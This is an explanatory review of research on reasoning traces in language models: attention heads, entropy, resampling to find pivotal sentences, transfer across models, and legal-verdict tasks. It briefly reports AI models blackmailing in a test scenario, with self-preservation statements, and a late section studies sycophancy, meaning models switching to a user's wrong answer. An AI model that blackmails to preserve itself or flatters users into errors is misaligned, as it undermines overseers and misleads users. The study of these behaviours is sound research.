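Removing 128 heads made no significant difference in either condition. At 256 heads, the gap between receiver heads and controls was four points, far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The gap was statistically significant only at 512 heads (p = 0.02), and it was about the same when the team excluded responses that reached the length limit without an answer.

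This is moderate evidence that receiver heads matter more than the average head. The gap appears only when the model has lost more than a quarter of its heads, at which point even removing control heads cuts accuracy by 27 points. The significance test is based on variation between problems, so if the team chose the control heads only once, another random choice might give a different gap. However, some late layers had too few other heads to serve as controls, so the two conditions overlapped, which may have made the gap smaller.

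Removing heads with a narrower function can have a much clearer effect. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) studied a model that reasons about images and selected heads by how strongly they attend to the part of the image containing the evidence. When the model answered without reasoning, removing eight of these heads cut accuracy from 52.6 to 36.8 percent, while removing eight random heads from the same layers had no effect. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long trace gives a model many chances to correct errors or make up for missing heads, which could explain why they had to remove so many.

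Even a large effect from removing receiver heads wouldn't show that the sentences they attend to are pivotal, because the same heads may also have other functions. An informal follow-up, *Exploration of Counterfactual Importance and Attention Heads*, measured counterfactual importance after removing receiver heads. The importance of planning sentences doubled, and that of computation sentences fell. But the experiment used one problem and 12 rollouts, and the similarity filter would leave only about half of those rollouts, too few for a reliable estimate.

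### Other ways to score tokens and steps

Later work has adapted the idea, often to decide which parts of a trace to use in training. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the same kurtosis method to find influential sentences in traces from a smaller distilled model. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens instead. *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) score longer steps, but they select heads differently and count attention from different parts of the text.

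| Work | Unit | Attention that counts | Heads that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | Sentence | Average from sentences at least 4 later | Those with the highest kurtosis |
| Li and colleagues | Token | Average from tokens about 10 to 100 later | Those that look back furthest |
| Liu and colleagues | Paragraph | Total from paragraphs at least 4 later | The one that gives the paragraph its highest score |
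| Nie and colleagues | Passage | Total from the final solution, per token of the passage | Those that best separate essential from redundant passages |

### Scoring tokens by how far attention reaches

Li and colleagues sort the heads of Qwen3-4B-Base by how far back they attend on average. If a token puts half its attention on the preceding token and half on the token 99 positions back, the average distance is 50. They treat the 30 percent of heads with the longest distances as global and the 30 percent with the shortest as local. They measure a token's future influence by the attention it gets from later tokens through global heads, and call tokens with high values anchors.

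Li and colleagues use local heads to find where a new phrase begins. Within a familiar phrase such as "by the way", these heads attend mostly to the words just before, but at the start of a phrase they attend further back. The measure is again an average distance, but any distance above a limit (10 tokens in the training experiments) counts as the limit. For the token in the example, it would be 5.5. They suggest that the model plans its next step at the peaks of this measure, and that an anchor often appears there or shortly afterwards. In 70 responses, 53 percent of the peaks in future influence followed or coincided with a peak in distance, compared with 37 percent expected by chance.

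Global heads and receiver heads give moderately similar results. When Li and colleagues computed future influence from each set of heads, the peaks coincided 61 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent by chance. They say the two ways of choosing heads lead to the same conclusions, although about four in ten peaks don't match.

Token entropy is also higher at the peaks in attention distance, averaging 0.36 compared with 0.24 at random positions. The two measures aren't interchangeable, though, because with an average of 0.36, at most 54 percent of the peaks can have an entropy above 0.672, the threshold for the top fifth of tokens in Qwen3-8B's traces.

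Li and colleagues tested whether anchors affect what follows by replacing tokens with other likely candidates and letting the model continue greedily. They then divided the number of content words shared by the new and original continuations by the number that appeared in either. This overlap was 0.534 after changing tokens with high future influence and 0.631 after changing tokens with low influence. If each continuation had 100 distinct content words, about 70 would be shared in the first case and 77 in the second.

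Overlap was lower for high-influence tokens in 87 percent of trials. Li and colleagues conclude that these tokens causally govern the model's planning, but the test supports a weaker claim. It measures changes in wording rather than in answers, and swapping even a low-influence token changed much of the text. High- and low-influence tokens may also differ in entropy and position. High-influence tokens become more common towards the end of a response, where less text remains to compare.

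Li and colleagues also used their scores in reinforcement learning. Their best version raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on five mathematics tests from 39.4 to 43.2 percent, compared with 40.1 percent when they gave extra credit to high-entropy tokens instead. Training software normally discards attention weights to save memory, so they ran an extra pass over each response to get them. They used weights from only five layers in the middle third of the model, whereas R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's receiver heads are most common in late layers.

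### Comparing attention with entropy

Liu and colleagues tested their scores against entropy more directly. They set the attention to one chosen step to zero while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B worked on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Accuracy fell most when the step was in the top 20 percent by attention, less when it was in the top 20 percent by entropy, and least when it was in the bottom 80 percent by attention.

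Part of the advantage may come from position. Liu and colleagues add up the attention from later steps instead of averaging it, so early steps have more terms in their totals. In the eight-sentence example, sentences 1 and 4 have the same average, but their totals are 0.08 and 0.02. The team also found that blocking an early step did more damage than blocking a late one. Steps with high scores could therefore look more important than high-entropy steps because they come earlier. Choosing both kinds of step from the same part of the trace would control for position.

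### Attention from the final answer

Nie and colleagues look for the steps that a model attends to when it writes up its solution after the trace. They had three language models label steps in traces for 300 fairly easy questions as essential or redundant, and kept only the labels all three agreed on. They scored each attention head by how often it gave an essential step more attention than a redundant one. The best heads in two distilled models did so in 95 and 96 percent of pairs, while most heads did no better than chance.

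For harder problems from AIME 2024, the team used the best head to score the steps in successful traces and removed either the top or the bottom 30 percent. The model then wrote its solution from the remaining steps. Removing the top steps reduced the share of problems for which at least one of 32 solutions was correct, while removing the bottom steps made little difference.

*CRISP* (2026) found a similar contrast using attention from the marker that closes the trace. Removing the steps that received the most attention made the model much worse at predicting the final answer, while removing those that received the least had only a slight effect.

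These experiments are good evidence that attention can identify text that a model needs in order to write its answer. But like forced answers, they assign little importance to a plan whose results are already in the trace.

Other researchers look beyond attention weights to the model's activations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found heads in the middle layers of distilled DeepSeek models that closely follow the reasoning as the model writes its answer. They then tested how far the answer depends on the reasoning using activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) trains small classifiers on the activations of individual heads to find those that distinguish steps that continue a line of reasoning from steps that depart from it. A head can do well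 on this test without concentrating its attention on any particular sentence, so it need not be a receiver head.

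## Whether different models show the same pattern

Much of the evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, or from models that DeepSeek-AI distilled from R1. Whether the findings hold for other models depends on what counts as the same pattern. Two models reading the same text might be uncertain at the same positions. In the traces they write themselves, the same types of sentence might have the largest effects, or the words that accompany right answers and those that accompany wrong ones might be the same for both models. Both models might also contain attention heads that have similar functions.

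Models that share one pattern may not share another. For example, two models can both write "wait" often, while only one of them tends to find the answer soon afterwards.

### Uncertain positions before and after training

The closest match is between a base model and the same model after further training. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO for 1,360 steps and had the final model answer the questions in six mathematics benchmarks, 16 times each. They then ran the base model and several intermediate versions on those responses and identified the 20 percent of positions where each version's entropy was highest. The base model shared 86.67 percent of these positions with the final model. In a 1,000-token response, that is about 173 of 200 positions, whereas two unrelated rankings would share about 40.

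Most of the decline in overlap with the base model came in two drops. The overlap was still 98.7 percent at step 112, stayed at 93 percent from step 160 to step 800, and was about 87 percent from step 840 onwards. Entropy also rose most where it was already high in the base model. Wang and colleagues conclude that RLVR largely keeps the base model's pattern of uncertainty and mainly adjusts the positions that were already uncertain.

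This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't create the uncertain positions from scratch, but it doesn't show how similar two unrelated models would be. For almost any model, the next token is uncertain at the start of a sentence and predictable at the end of a long word, so a Llama model given the same responses might agree with Qwen far more often than chance. The two families split text into different tokens, which complicates the comparison, but researchers could compare positions at the start of each word. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the 86.67 percent comes from shared ancestry.

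Two models can also fork at the same positions but favor different tokens there. Suppose one model gives "Multiply" a probability of 60 percent and "Add" 40 percent, and another model gives the reverse. The entropy is 0.67 in both. If only "Multiply" leads to the right answer, the first model succeeds 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent.

Distilled models may keep less of the base model's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on fixed text, which includes distillation, pushes probability towards a single token, lowering entropy at uncertain positions. Their overlap figures cover only reinforcement learning, so this is still a hypothesis.

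### Sentence types in a Llama model

Bogdan and colleagues repeated their resampling experiment, using the same ten questions and procedure, on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has a different base model from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The success probability again rose and fell sharply at certain sentences. Plans and expressions of doubt again had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. They take this as a sign that their measure captures something fundamental about reasoning traces.

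The result makes it unlikely that the ranking is a quirk of one model. It is weaker evidence that the ranking holds for other questions, because success on these ten may depend on choosing the right method whichever model attempts them, as it seems to on the hexadecimal problem. The replication also reuses the similarity filter. If the filter's trouble with numbers lowers the scores of calculations in Qwen's traces, it will do the same in Llama's, and the two models' rankings will agree because of the filter.

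A narrower result covers more developers. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, statements of self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models tested.

### Receiver heads in both models

An attention head in one model has no exact counterpart in another, so a shared mechanism can only mean that both models contain heads that behave alike. Bogdan and colleagues found that a minority of heads in the distilled Llama model concentrate on a few sentences much more than the other heads do. Like Qwen's receiver heads, these attended most to plans, doubts and self-checks. Each of these three sentence types received significantly more attention than either calculations or recalled facts (p ≤ 0.01 in all six comparisons).

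However, the team averaged over the top 64 heads instead of the top 16 because this made the differences in the Llama model more pronounced. Choosing the number of heads after seeing the results makes the p-values look stronger than they are, although the same sentence types ranked highest with either number.

Other Qwen results didn't hold for Llama. Receiver heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B are most common in late layers, but the Llama model shows no such trend. Bogdan and colleagues also ran the Qwen traces through a base version of Qwen-14B. The sentences that drew the most attention from the top 16 heads received 1.8 times as much in the reasoning model as in the base model. The same test with Llama showed no difference, and they call their conclusion about base models "somewhat tenuous".

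This failure matters because the base-model comparison was the main evidence that training on reasoning strengthens receiver heads. If a Llama base model has them to the same degree, they may be part of how language models process long texts in general. A head that repeatedly attends to a few key sentences would be just as useful for processing a legal contract. The Qwen difference could also arise because the reasoning model was processing text it had generated and the base model was not. Testing both models on a long text that neither generated would help settle this.

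### Words that accompany right and wrong answers

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared the words that models use in traces with right and wrong answers on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. They looked only at the first word after each blank line, where a new step usually begins. For each trace, they averaged the probability that the model gave a word at those points.

The table shows some of the results, in percent, for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-32B) and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that probably has the same base model. A dash means the word isn't on that model's published list.

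| Word | R1-32B, right | R1-32B, wrong | QwQ-32B, right | QwQ-32B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15.40 | 25.75 | – | – |
| Alternatively | 3.74 | 8.98 | 7.81 | 17.75 |
| But | 3.74 | 7.23 | – | – |
| Therefore | 4.14 | 1.60 | 7.58 | 3.59 |
| The | 5.02 | 3.14 | 5.49 | 8.54 |

In both models, "therefore" is associated with right answers and "alternatively" with wrong ones. The word "the" is associated with right answers in one model and wrong answers in the other, which suggests that some of these associations have little to do with reasoning.

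For each model, Hwang and colleagues list the five words most strongly linked to right answers and the five most strongly linked to wrong ones. Among the Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters distilled from R1, any two share eight of their ten words. They also compared three 32B models with different training: R1-32B, QwQ-32B and s1.1-32B, which was trained on only about 1,000 examples. Any two of these share six or seven words.

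The team concludes that the words depend more on training than on size. The lists are consistent with this, but the gap is only one or two words out of ten, and a small change in the data could alter a list. For example, "if" is on the R1-32B list with a difference of about a third of a percentage point.

The associations don't show that "wait" leads to errors. Most wrong answers come from hard problems, and a model may write "wait" more often on hard problems even if doing so helps. Comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem would remove much of the effect of difficulty.

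An experiment in the same paper suggests that the words help. When Hwang and colleagues suppressed the words linked to wrong answers, average accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.3 percent for R1-32B and from 74.7 to 70.1 percent for QwQ-32B. Suppressing the words linked to right answers lowered accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively. In s1.1-32B, accuracy rose from 70.2 to 71.2 percent when they suppressed the words linked to wrong answers, and to 74.9 percent when they suppressed those linked to right ones.

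Hwang and colleagues suspect that s1.1-32B copied the words from its few examples without learning when to use them. That is possible, but if the three benchmarks count equally, one AIME problem is worth 1.1 points, so most of these changes amount to only a few problems. The suppressed groups also include ordinary words such as "in" and "if", so the losses can't all be attributed to "wait" and "alternatively".

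### The same word with different uses

R1-32B and s1.1-32B have the same base model and were both trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but they use "wait" differently. Hwang and colleagues made the models answer at points along each trace and marked where the probability of the right answer rose fastest. Before that point, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as R1-32B. But a "wait" in R1-32B's traces was about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in that probability. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, R1-32B wrote "wait" more often than s1.1-32B.

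The two models therefore tend to use the same wording, but its apparent effect differs between them. Part of the difference may reflect ability. R1-32B solves more problems, so large rises may come sooner after any word it writes, including "wait". Comparing rollouts with and without "wait" at the same positions would show what the word contributes, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks such tests.

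Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, studied how the first word of a reasoning step relates to the kind of step it begins. They collected R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces on the 2023 AMC problems and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, sort the steps into statements, summaries, reflections and changes of direction. Steps that began with "wait" were consistently reflections, while those that began with "then" were mostly statements. Ling and colleagues argue that such words select how the model thinks in the next step. However, if DeepSeek-V3 saw the first word when it sorted each step, part of this link comes from the labeling, because almost anything after "wait" sounds like a reflection.

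Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which a larger model chose only the first token of each step and a smaller one wrote everything else. The larger model supplied 2.9 percent of the text, and accuracy rose by 6.2 percent on average. This suggests that a good opening for one model is often good for another, at least when the larger model is given the smaller one's work so far.

Ling and colleagues also report that when software picked the opening words at random from a short list, average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 51.0 to 48.0 percent for the 1.5B model and from 63.7 to 59.4 percent for the 7B model. The choice of word clearly has some effect, but both models kept more than 90 percent of their usual accuracy, so most of these openings can't be decisive.

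### How abruptly success changes

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured success probability at points along traces from six models, using 128 rollouts at each point. The table gives the percentages of correct AIME 2024 traces with a sharp rise, with a sharp drop, and with steady progress without any sizeable drop. It leaves out problems that a model always solves.

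| Model | Reasoning model | Sharp rise | Sharp drop | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62 | 9.5 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46 | 33 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 37 | 40 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55 | 41 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36 | 18 | 36 |

Sharp rises appear in more than a third of the traces from every model, so sudden progress isn't limited to one model family. Sharp drops are much less consistent across models. Bachmann and colleagues say that reasoning models tend to have more erratic curves because they often abandon a good approach to explore another, but their figures don't divide the models that way. The two Llama models' curves are more like those of Qwen3-0.6B than those of the Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen3-32B makes steady progress more than twice as often as either Llama model.

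Each model's figures also cover a different set of problems, because a model that never solves a problem has no correct traces for it. The chance of success can rise more sharply during a correct trace if it started low. Comparing the models on problems that are equally difficult for each model would make the percentages easier to interpret.

### Continuing another model's trace

If a step matters because it resolves the hard part of a problem, it should help other models too. Bachmann and colleagues give an example from the 1989 AIME, which becomes easy for anyone who knows that

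n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

For instance, with n = 28, the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 is 869. A solver that uses this identity needs only simple arithmetic.

To test whether such steps transfer, the team gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening of a trace by a stronger model and let it continue. On AIME 2025, as little as 20 percent of the trace improved the smaller model's accuracy considerably, and it solved problems it had previously failed. Traces from Qwen3-32B helped more than traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Two models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, also improved when they continued from part of a solution by Qwen3-235B.

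This is good evidence that the useful content of a trace isn't specific to the model that wrote it, but it doesn't show that the models share pivotal sentences. The opening fifth of a long trace contains a lot of finished work, which could help a weaker model a little at a time. It may also contain the answer, since some of the traces that Scalena and colleagues studied settled on an answer within the first quarter. The Qwen3-235B solutions were also written up after its reasoning, so even their opening lines could follow a method that had already worked in that reasoning.

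A more direct test would be to take a sentence that is pivotal for one model and have the other model continue the trace from just before it and, separately, from just after it. If the success probability jumps for both models, the sentence is a turning point for both.

Some turning points probably wouldn't transfer to other models. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B's chance of success rises when it identifies a symmetry in the problem, and again when it finds the root of a cubic equation. It then rises sharply at a simple piece of arithmetic that this model often gets wrong. A model that does this arithmetic reliably would show no rise there. Bachmann and colleagues also describe a trace in which working out a system of two equations barely changes the chance of success, and the hard part is substituting the first value to find the second.

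How well two models agree can also depend on the measure. Suppose any model has a 90 percent chance of solving a problem if it writes a certain identity, and no chance otherwise. A weak model finds the identity in 10 percent of its attempts, so writing it raises the chance of success from 9 to 90 percent. A strong model finds it in 95 percent of attempts, so its chance rises only from 85.5 to 90 percent. Tracking success along the trace would identify the sentence with the identity as pivotal only for the weak model. The sentence's counterfactual importance would be equally high for both models, because that measure compares it only with replacements that say something else.

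### The entropy mask on a Llama model

Most tests of training on high-entropy tokens used Qwen models, but Wang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B. The base model solved only about 1 percent of the training problems and often repeated itself early in reinforcement learning, so they had Qwen3-32B write solutions and trained the Llama model to imitate 10,000 correct ones. They then used the remaining 7,398 problems for reinforcement learning, with and without the mask that limits training to high-entropy tokens.

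The masked version scored higher on AIME 2024 during training and wrote longer responses, as the Qwen models had. Wang and colleagues find this less convincing than their Qwen results because both versions scored poorly. Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs showed that scores on this test vary a lot between training runs, so a single comparison between two weak models adds little support.

The mixed results of HICRA, the method that favours planning tokens, are another reason to doubt that gains on Qwen models will carry over to Llama.

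### Models that learned from the same teacher

The Llama model in the mask experiment had learned from Qwen3-32B's solutions before reinforcement learning. Both models in the sentence study were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Agreement between such models is weaker evidence that the pattern is general than agreement between models that learned to reason independently of each other.

A distilled model learns both where its teacher states plans or doubts and what tends to follow them. If R1 usually carries out a plan once it has stated one, both students will learn to do the same, and plans will strongly affect both students' answers. Their matching rankings could then both come from R1 and would not be independent evidence of a shared pattern.

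The 32B models in Hwang and colleagues' study allow a rough check, because they probably share a base model but differ in training. Two of them, s1.1-32B and R1-32B, are students of the same teacher model. In the published word lists, s1.1-32B shares six of its ten words with R1-32B and seven with QwQ-32B. This doesn't support the team's claim that s1.1-32B closely resembles R1-32B and that QwQ-32B differs more. The clearest sign of the common teacher is "wait", which is strongly linked to wrong answers in both students but missing from QwQ-32B's list.

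The distilled Qwen and Llama models allow the opposite comparison, since they share a teacher but have different base models. Their sentence types ranked similarly, but their receiver heads were in different layers, and only Qwen's differed from those of its base model. Perhaps the teacher shapes what a model writes, while the base model determines which heads act as receiver heads. That would fit the results, but two comparisons are too few to establish it.

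Different models could show the same pattern even without a common teacher. Base models from different developers were all trained on human mathematics, where a plan usually comes before the calculation. The problems also impose some order, because any solver that might choose a bad method is more likely to succeed after choosing a good one.

To separate these explanations, researchers could resample sentences from models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The Qwen3 models from the mask experiments are candidates because Wang and colleagues trained them directly from base models. Llama is harder to use, since its accuracy started at 1 percent. The transfer from GPT-OSS-20B to Qwen3-0.6B is less affected by the problem because the two models come from different developers, but it tests whether a trace is useful, not which of its sentences are pivotal.

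### Testing closed models

Researchers outside the companies can run few of these tests on closed reasoning models. Hwang and colleagues note that their method is less applicable to models such as GPT and Gemini because it requires token probabilities and complete traces. Other methods need different kinds of access.

| Method | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | The complete trace and the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position |
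| Resampling | The complete trace and a way to make the model continue from any point in it |
| Forced answers | The same, plus a way to add the phrase that asks for an answer |
| Receiver heads and attention suppression | The model's attention weights and control over its internal calculations |

Researchers can still study some closed models. Bigelow and colleagues could resample GPT-3.5 because it wrote its steps as part of an ordinary response, and they could see the token probabilities and resume from a chosen token. If a provider hides the trace, researchers can still sample many answers to the same question, but this gives only the success probability at the start, not how it changes during the reasoning.

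A summary can't replace the full reasoning trace. It may condense fifty sentences into one, or leave out the failed attempt that led the model to change its method. Even if it mentions a turning point, researchers who have only the summary can't cut the original trace there and let the model continue.

Outside researchers could paste part of an open model's trace into a closed model's prompt and ask it to finish the solution. This would resemble Bachmann and colleagues' transfer test and could show whether a particular step helps. But the closed model would treat the step as part of the question rather than as its own reasoning, and might start over. Finding the turning points in the closed model's own traces would still require access that the developer has but outside researchers may not.

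## Whether the pattern holds across tasks and trace styles

Most of the findings so far come from mathematics, and many from competition problems. These problems suit the methods because a program can check the answer. They also tend to reward choosing the right approach before calculating, which may be one reason planning sentences affect the answer so much. A model that judges a court case or answers a school science question may not have to make a comparable choice.

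Traces also differ in style. Some go straight from question to answer, while others repeatedly backtrack. A single opening word can influence which kind a model writes.

### Verdicts in invented court cases

In 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the methods of *Thought Anchors* to legal judgments in a five-day project for the ARENA training programme. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 92 criminal cases with conflicting evidence. In one, police find 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's apartment. Anything above 28 grams creates a presumption that he meant to sell it, but Brooks says he uses 3 to 4 grams a day and bought in bulk for a discount. A model acting as a judge's assistant reasons about the case and answers "guilty" or "innocent".

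The team sampled ten verdicts per case and called a case ambiguous if each verdict came up at least three times. Eighteen cases qualified. The label is rough because a case where the model convicts 20 percent of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of qualifying.

For these 18 cases, the team resampled sentences from a distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with 100 rollouts, presumably per sentence as in *Thought Anchors*. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into the same eight types. The team also ran a smaller check on five cases, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10 rollouts.

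Resampling some sentences hardly affected the verdict, while resampling others shifted it by 40 to 100 percentage points. With 100 rollouts on each side, a 40-point shift is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Qwen results are much less reliable because they use only 10 rollouts on each side, so the standard error of the difference can reach about 22 points.

The pivotal sentences were mostly fact retrieval, such as restating a piece of evidence, rather than planning or doubt as in mathematics. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect the task explains the difference, because a judge has to combine many facts and doesn't need a strict plan.

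That may be right, but the two results measure different things. Bogdan and colleagues compared the average importance of each sentence type, whereas the court-case result is about which types the pivotal sentences belong to. Both models retrieved facts very often. Suppose a trace has 60 fact-retrieval sentences, of which 10 percent are pivotal, and 5 planning sentences, of which 40 percent are. Then six of the eight pivotal sentences retrieve facts, even though a planning sentence is four times as likely to be pivotal.

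The mix of reasoning steps varies between tasks. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts reasoning into categories from education research, such as remembering, applying and analysing. Traces for mathematics problems consist largely of applying, while those for judging logical fallacies lean towards analysing and understanding. In a task about adjective order, remembering and understanding dominate early, and there is little applying throughout. Counts of pivotal sentences by type will therefore differ between tasks, even if a sentence of a given type is just as likely to be pivotal in one task as in another.

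The labels may also hide a similarity between tasks. Recalling a formula in mathematics usually follows from a plan, but in a case with evidence on both sides, choosing which fact to mention next can set the direction of the reasoning. For example, a model that turns to Brooks's heavy use is building the case for "innocent". GPT-4o would label that sentence fact retrieval, although it may guide the reasoning as a plan does.

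### Attention and early verdicts in the court cases

The team also checked, apparently in the small Qwen model, whether pivotal sentences attract more attention. The correlation between a sentence's average attention and its importance was 0.23, so attention accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in importance. Most pivotal sentences got less attention than average because the model attended mainly to recent text. The model didn't consistently attend to them when giving its verdict either.

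This correlation is close to the 0.22 that Bogdan and colleagues found for receiver heads, but the similarity means little because the court-case analysis includes nearby text and doesn't isolate receiver heads. If the importance scores come from only 10 rollouts, noise would also have lowered the correlation.

The team tracked the model's leaning by inserting "VERDICT:" after each sentence of traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B and subtracting the score of "guilty" from that of "innocent". A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88 percent chance of "innocent" if these are the only options. In the Brooks case, the leaning jumped towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia. It returned to neutral after the next sentence, which gave Brooks's innocent explanations for the scale and the bags. In some cases, the leaning reversed late in the trace.

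JeaniceK and colleagues see this as a sign of genuine deliberation, at least in some cases. But forced answers may not show which answer the reasoning will reach. If the model always lists the evidence for guilt, then the evidence against it, and finally acquits, forced verdicts would swing back and forth even though rollouts from every point would end in "innocent".

The team also trained classifiers to predict the forced verdict from the model's activations. The best one matched the verdict's direction for up to 95 percent of sentences in new court cases. Results on other kinds of judgment were mixed to poor, so what the classifiers learned was at least partly specific to court cases.

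In another experiment, the team deleted one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. Each sentence depended most on the one just before it. One link spanned 16 sentences, but both sentences contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", so the model may have been copying earlier wording. Deleting a fact from the indictment mainly affected the sentences that restated it. The team suggests deleting a fact together with all its restatements. The same problem occurs in a blackmail trace, where removed ideas reappear.

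The court-case team found most of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's receiver heads in layers 19 to 31 of 32. They describe this as consistent with *Thought Anchors*, but in that paper Bogdan and colleagues found the late-layer pattern in their Qwen model and no such trend in this Llama model. The results may differ because the two studies used different texts, or because the court-case team looked only at the few strongest heads.

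The team compared the highest-ranked sentences on different measures by eye and saw very little overlap. They didn't test this formally, and they couldn't properly compare resampling with deletion because they used the 70B model for one and the 8B model for the other. They contrast the low overlap they saw with a high correlation in *Thought Anchors*, but the correlation there averaged only 0.20 across all pairs of sentences, which is weak enough that we would expect little visible overlap.

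### Sentences that commit a model to a user's mistake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when it could have given a better answer. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) look for the sentences in a trace where this happens. They used multiple-choice questions from school science exams and kept only those that a model answered correctly more than half the time when asked neutrally. They then put each question at the end of a conversation in which the user shares worries or personal history, and had the user suggest a wrong answer.

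One question is about which events are most common at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The user, whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami, suggests tidal waves and sedimentation instead of the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. If the model is forced to answer after four sentences, the odds favour the correct answer by about 220 to 1. The fifth sentence mentions the village and leans towards the user's suggestion, and the odds become 11 to 1 against the correct answer. Duszenko and colleagues say that this sentence commits the model. But after the next sentence, which says that earthquakes and volcanoes are definitely related, the odds return to about even, so the commitment wasn't yet firm.

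Their main measure uses rollouts instead of forced answers. They sample 20 rollouts from just before a sentence and 20 from just after it. They call the sentence a *sycophantic anchor* if accuracy falls by at least 50 percentage points, and a *correct reasoning anchor* if it rises by at least that much. For 509 traces of about 20 sentences each, this takes more than 200,000 rollouts.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87 percent of the 101 sycophantic traces contained a strong anchor, compared with 13 percent of the 408 correct ones. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophantic reasoning depends on individual pivotal sentences while correct reasoning is more spread out.

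The definition could produce most of that contrast. Suppose the model starts with an 80 percent chance of answering correctly, which is the share of correct traces among the 509. From there, accuracy can fall by up to 80 points in a sycophantic trace but rise by at most 20 in a correct one. A correct trace can contain a 50-point rise only if its accuracy first falls to 50 percent or lower. Comparing questions where the model starts near 50 percent would make the largest possible rise and fall about equal.

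The number of anchors is also hard to reconcile with the definition. The paper counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors, but its percentages imply that only about 141 traces contain any, an average of about ten each. Ten drops of 50 points total 500, and accuracy can fall by at most 100 points overall, so it would have to rise by 400 points across the other ten or so sentences. Either accuracy rises and falls sharply through most of these traces, or the count uses a looser rule than the stated one. Some published examples, such as "Maybe I should double-check the solubility of sugar and salt," don't commit the model to anything.

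### Detecting these sentences in four models

Duszenko and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise anchors from a model's activations at the end of a sentence. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, as well as Falcon-H1R-7B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning and combines attention with another mechanism for carrying information forward. The table gives accuracy in percent; guessing would score 50. The last two columns use a looser threshold of 20 points and compare the probe with a classifier given only the words.

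| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor? | Probe at end of prompt → at anchor | Probe, looser threshold | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6 | 55.1 → 72.9 | 91.9 | 76.7 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3 | 66.7 → 78.4 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1 | 63.2 → 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8 | 68.3 → 76.8 | 75.2 | 72.3 |

The probes scored well above chance in every model, but they clearly outperformed predictions based on the words only in the Llama model. In Falcon, the word-based predictions did better. The team suggests that Falcon stores the relevant information in components the probes didn't examine, but didn't test this.

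A probe could also score well by recognising which conversation a sentence came from. The paper describes random splits into training and test data. Unless those splits kept each conversation's sentences together, a probe could learn from the training sentences which conversations ended in agreement and use that to classify test sentences from the same conversations.

The team interprets the rise in accuracy between the prompt and the anchor as evidence that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. This interpretation fits the Llama model best. In the other three models, more than half of the accuracy above chance was already present at the end of the prompt.

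These traces may also differ from those in the hint experiment, where the answer shifted gradually but the text never mentioned the hint. Sycophantic anchors often mention the user, and the word "user" appears about ten times as often in them as in correct reasoning anchors. An influence that appears in the text can take effect in one sentence, while an unstated one has to act through many smaller choices.

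### Sequential and diffuse reasoning

In the later version of *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues claim that links between sentences can show how sequential or diffuse the reasoning is in different subjects. Sequential reasoning would mean that each step depends mainly on the one before it, and diffuse reasoning that a step draws on many earlier ones.

If the claim is right, pivotal sentences should be easier to find in some subjects than in others. Changing one step in a single chain of reasoning can change everything after it, whereas a conclusion based on ten separate facts still has the support of the other nine if one is removed.

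However, they also say that the links can predict how difficult a problem is, so a difference between law and algebra could come from a difference in difficulty. Comparing subjects would require questions that the model solves equally often. It would also require ruling out repeated wording, which may account for some of the long-range links in the court cases.

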